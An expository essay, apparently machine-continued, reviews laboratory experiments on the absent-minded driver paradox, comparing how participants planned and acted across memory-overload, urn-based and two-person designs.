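These experiments are difficult mainly because people usually remember what they chose a minute ago. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot induce absentmindedness, so they tested Gilboa's game between two agents instead. Later experimenters tried to make a single person forget.

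### Forgetting by overload

Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, gave 54 students in Arkansas too much to keep track of. Each student used a handheld device, often in a busy place such as the student union. Every five seconds the device showed a map of a road with two exits, and the student had to choose "exit" or "stay" while also matching a letter for ten cents. Over 30 rounds, each student saw each of 15 maps twice. The first choice on a map applied to the first exit and the second to the second exit.

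The students then took a memory test. Excluding the maps from the first and last rounds, they averaged 7.5 correct answers out of 14, compared with the 7 expected from guessing. They recognised 63 per cent of the maps they had seen, but also said they had seen 55 per cent of the new ones.

One map paid $1 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $2 at the end, which is the driver's problem with a dollar added to every payoff. If the driver cannot randomise, the best plan is to stay on the road, but by Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, exiting is better once the driver is at an exit. Of the 51 students who answered both times, 65 per cent took the first exit. At the end of the session, the students programmed a car that had to do the same thing at both exits. On this map, 54 per cent took the first exit themselves but programmed the car to stay.

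Later experimenters pointed out that this comparison is flawed because a student on the road could exit on one occasion and stay on the other, but the programmed car could not. The students had options on the road that they didn't have when planning, and some exiting is sensible for a driver who can vary his choice. This can't account for all of the students' exits, though, because a driver using the best coin would exit only one time in three.

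Another result suggests that five seconds was too short for careful thought. One map paid $1, $4 and $3, and another paid $2, $5 and $4. The second map is the same problem with a dollar added to each payoff, and staying is better on both, even by Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. Yet 36 per cent of students took the first exit on the first map and 64 per cent on the second.

### The same urn in both stages

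In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (2013), Levati, Uhl and Zultan removed the time limit and let people randomise in the same way when planning and when acting. Their 144 participants were students in Jena, Germany. For each map, a participant filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball at each intersection. An urn with 67 "continue" balls works like the driver's 2/3 coin.

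The first stage, planning, used 14 roads with different payoffs, each drawn on four background colours, for a total of 56 maps. Participants filled one urn per map, and the computer used that urn at both intersections. They knew a second stage would follow, but not what it would involve.

In the action stage, every map appeared twice, but never consecutively, and participants filled a new urn each time. Each participant made 144 decisions, including those for some extra maps. The maps looked so alike that it was hard to remember whether one had appeared before. Participants saw no results until the end of the session, when they received about €35 on average.

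Levati and colleagues ran the action stage in two versions. In the *induced* version, the urn from a map's first appearance applied to the first intersection, so a participant could guess from the time that a late map was probably a repeat. In the *imposed* version, the computer decided at random which appearance counted for which intersection, so even a participant with perfect memory could not have known the position. At every map, half of the participants in each version also had to guess which intersection they were at and bet on their guess. Each of the four combinations had 36 participants.

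The game differs from the driver's problem in that a map appeared a second time even if the first urn had produced "exit", though the second urn then had no effect on the payoff. Participants therefore always make exactly two decisions per game, so thirding and double halving agree, and half of all decisions are first ones whatever the participant does. Evidential reasoning also recommends the best plan here under either rule for belief.

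The theories still differ on what to do on the road. Under Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, a participant should exit more often than planned. If she believes that she followed the best plan at any earlier intersection, she should halve her probability of continuing. Under Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation, she has no reason to depart from the best plan. These predictions are the same in all four combinations.

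### The gap between plan and action

Ten of the roads had their highest payoff at the second exit. One of them paid 0 at the first exit, 40 at the second and 10 for continuing past both. These are ten times the driver's payoffs. The table gives the average probability of continuing on that road, in per cent. The best plan is to continue with a probability of 67 per cent, and half of that is 33 per cent.

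| Version | Plan | On the road | After guessing "first" | After guessing "second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced, with guesses | 78 | 44 | 84 | 32 |
| Induced, without guesses | 77 | 53 | – | – |
| Imposed, with guesses | 74 | 69 | 75 | 59 |
| Imposed, without guesses | 80 | 76 | – | – |

Once on the road, participants exited more often than they had planned to, on all ten roads and in all four combinations. Of these 40 differences, 35 are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the other five come from the imposed version. Across the ten roads, the average probability of continuing was 69 per cent of the planned probability in the induced version and 85 per cent in the imposed version, both well above the 50 per cent that halving would produce.

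Better memory in the induced version doesn't seem to explain the gap. After Levati and colleagues controlled for how far the session had gone, participants were only about two percentage points more likely to continue at the first intersection than at the second. In their bets, participants chose the safest option 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent in the imposed version, where they were guessing the result of a coin toss.

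Levati and colleagues conclude that absentminded people who cannot commit themselves are prone to abandon their plans. Their data support this, at least for the induced version. It is less clear that participants abandoned their plans for the reason Piccione and Rubinstein gave.

### What participants may have been doing

In that calculation, the driver lowers p because he doesn't know where he is. The participants seem to have guessed where they were and then acted partly as if they knew. In the induced version, when they guessed "first", their average probability of continuing was higher than planned on nine of the ten roads. The gap in that version came from decisions where they guessed "second". Even in the imposed version, where a guess was worth nothing, participants exited more after guessing "second" than after guessing "first".

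Results from one of the control roads support the same conclusion. This road paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end, so the best plan is always to exit, and neither theory gives a reason to depart from it. Participants gave continuing an average probability of 2 per cent in the planning stage and 23 per cent in the action stage. Someone who knew she was at the second intersection would continue, because 30 is more than 10. Levati and colleagues suggest that the thought of being at the second intersection influenced participants even though they couldn't know they were there.

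A rule of thumb like this can produce a number that looks like a theoretical prediction. On the road with the driver's payoffs, the average in the induced version with guesses was 44.4 per cent, almost exactly 4/9, which is the time-consistent strategy in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense for both this game and the original. The match is probably a coincidence. Participants continued far more often after guessing "first" than after guessing "second", which someone who had worked out 4/9 would have had no reason to do, and the averages in the other three groups were 53, 69 and 76 per cent.

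Participants given the driver's payoffs planned to continue more often than is best. Even on Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation, someone who expects to continue too often at the other intersection should exit at this one, so the gap on such a road is weak evidence against their account.

Three of the ten roads provide a sharper test, because on those the average plan in every group was to continue less often than was optimal. Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation then favours continuing more often than planned. In the induced version, participants clearly continued less often than planned. They also did so in the imposed version, but only two of the six differences there are significant at the 5 per cent level.

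Leaving the plan sometimes improved the average choice. On the three roads where the best probability of continuing was lowest, between 25 and 38 per cent, the average planned probability was too high in every group, and the average choice on the road was closer to the best plan.

Time may also account for some of the gap. The planning stage always came first, and participants continued less and less often as the action stage went on. In the imposed version, the time of a decision gives no information about which intersection it is for, yet the rate of continuing still fell over the stage by an estimated 4 percentage points or so with guesses and about 13 without. Some participants may have become tired or changed their habits. Reversing the order of the stages for half of them would have helped separate these effects from the effect of being on the road.

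The design also fixes how much control a participant has, a point on which the theorists disagree. In the action stage, each urn applied to only one intersection, as Aumann, Hart and Perry assume. A participant who lowered p because she thought her new urn would also cover a later intersection was mistaken about the rules, though she could reasonably have expected to fill a similar urn next time. The gap therefore shows that people can depart from a plan under these rules, but it can't show that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver is right to assume more control.

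### Two people in the driver's place

Huck and Müller avoided the problem of memory by using two people for each trip. As Deck and Sarangi describe the design, both members of a pair received the same payoff. One chose for the first exit and the other for the second, but neither knew which exit was theirs or whether the other had already chosen.

With the driver's payoffs, Gilboa's game has one symmetric equilibrium, in which both people continue with probability 2/3, and two better equilibria, in which one person continues and the other exits. People who meet a new partner every round cannot settle who exits, and Huck and Müller found strong support for the symmetric equilibrium in that case. Deck and Sarangi report that when the same two people stayed together, pairs came to coordinate, with one exiting and the other continuing.

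The contrast fits the theory well, because a fixed pair can use its history to give the partners different roles, and the driver has no such history. In the imposed version of the urn experiment, a participant with a good memory could have done something similar by continuing at one appearance of a map and exiting at the other. With payoffs ten times the driver's, this would have earned her 20 on average, compared with 13.3 from the best urn. Levati and colleagues found no sign that participants did this.

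The result with changing partners is less informative about how people reason. Suppose each participant leans towards whichever action has paid better lately. If more than two thirds of the group continue, exiting pays better, and if fewer do, continuing pays better. The group will therefore tend to move towards 2/3 without anyone thinking about which intersection they are at. The average would also be 2/3 if nobody randomised, but two thirds of the group always continued and the rest always exited.

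Splitting the driver into two people also assumes one answer to the dispute, since no participant could control what happened at the other exit. According to Levati and colleagues, the experiment did not ask for plans made in advance. It could therefore test whether people reach Gilboa's equilibrium, but not whether a person who has made a plan is tempted to abandon it.

Deck and Sarangi add that participants may exit less often with a partner than they would alone. Someone who exits risks the partner's money as well as her own, and people may also like to leave a decision to others.

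### An investor with nothing to forget

*Temptation and Retirement Accounts* (Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment that turned the driver into someone saving for retirement. A safe asset paid 1, and a risky one paid 0 or 4 on a coin toss. Participants planned which asset to choose, watched exit signs flash past too quickly to count, and then decided whether to "exit", which meant taking the risky asset. Of the 27 participants, 16 planned to take the safe asset and did so, 8 planned to take it but switched to the risky one, and 3 did something else.

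Salaghe and colleagues interpret the switch as the driver's paradox, but their participants made only one choice on the road, so they had no earlier choice to forget. The risky asset also had an expected payoff of 2 from the start, so a participant who wanted the highest expected payoff should have planned to take it. When the experimenters asked participants in early trials which asset they planned to choose, many did not pick the safe one. The experimenters then asked which asset they *should* plan to choose, and more of them picked the safe one. The eight who switched may have been abandoning a plan that the question had encouraged, rather than one that was best for them.
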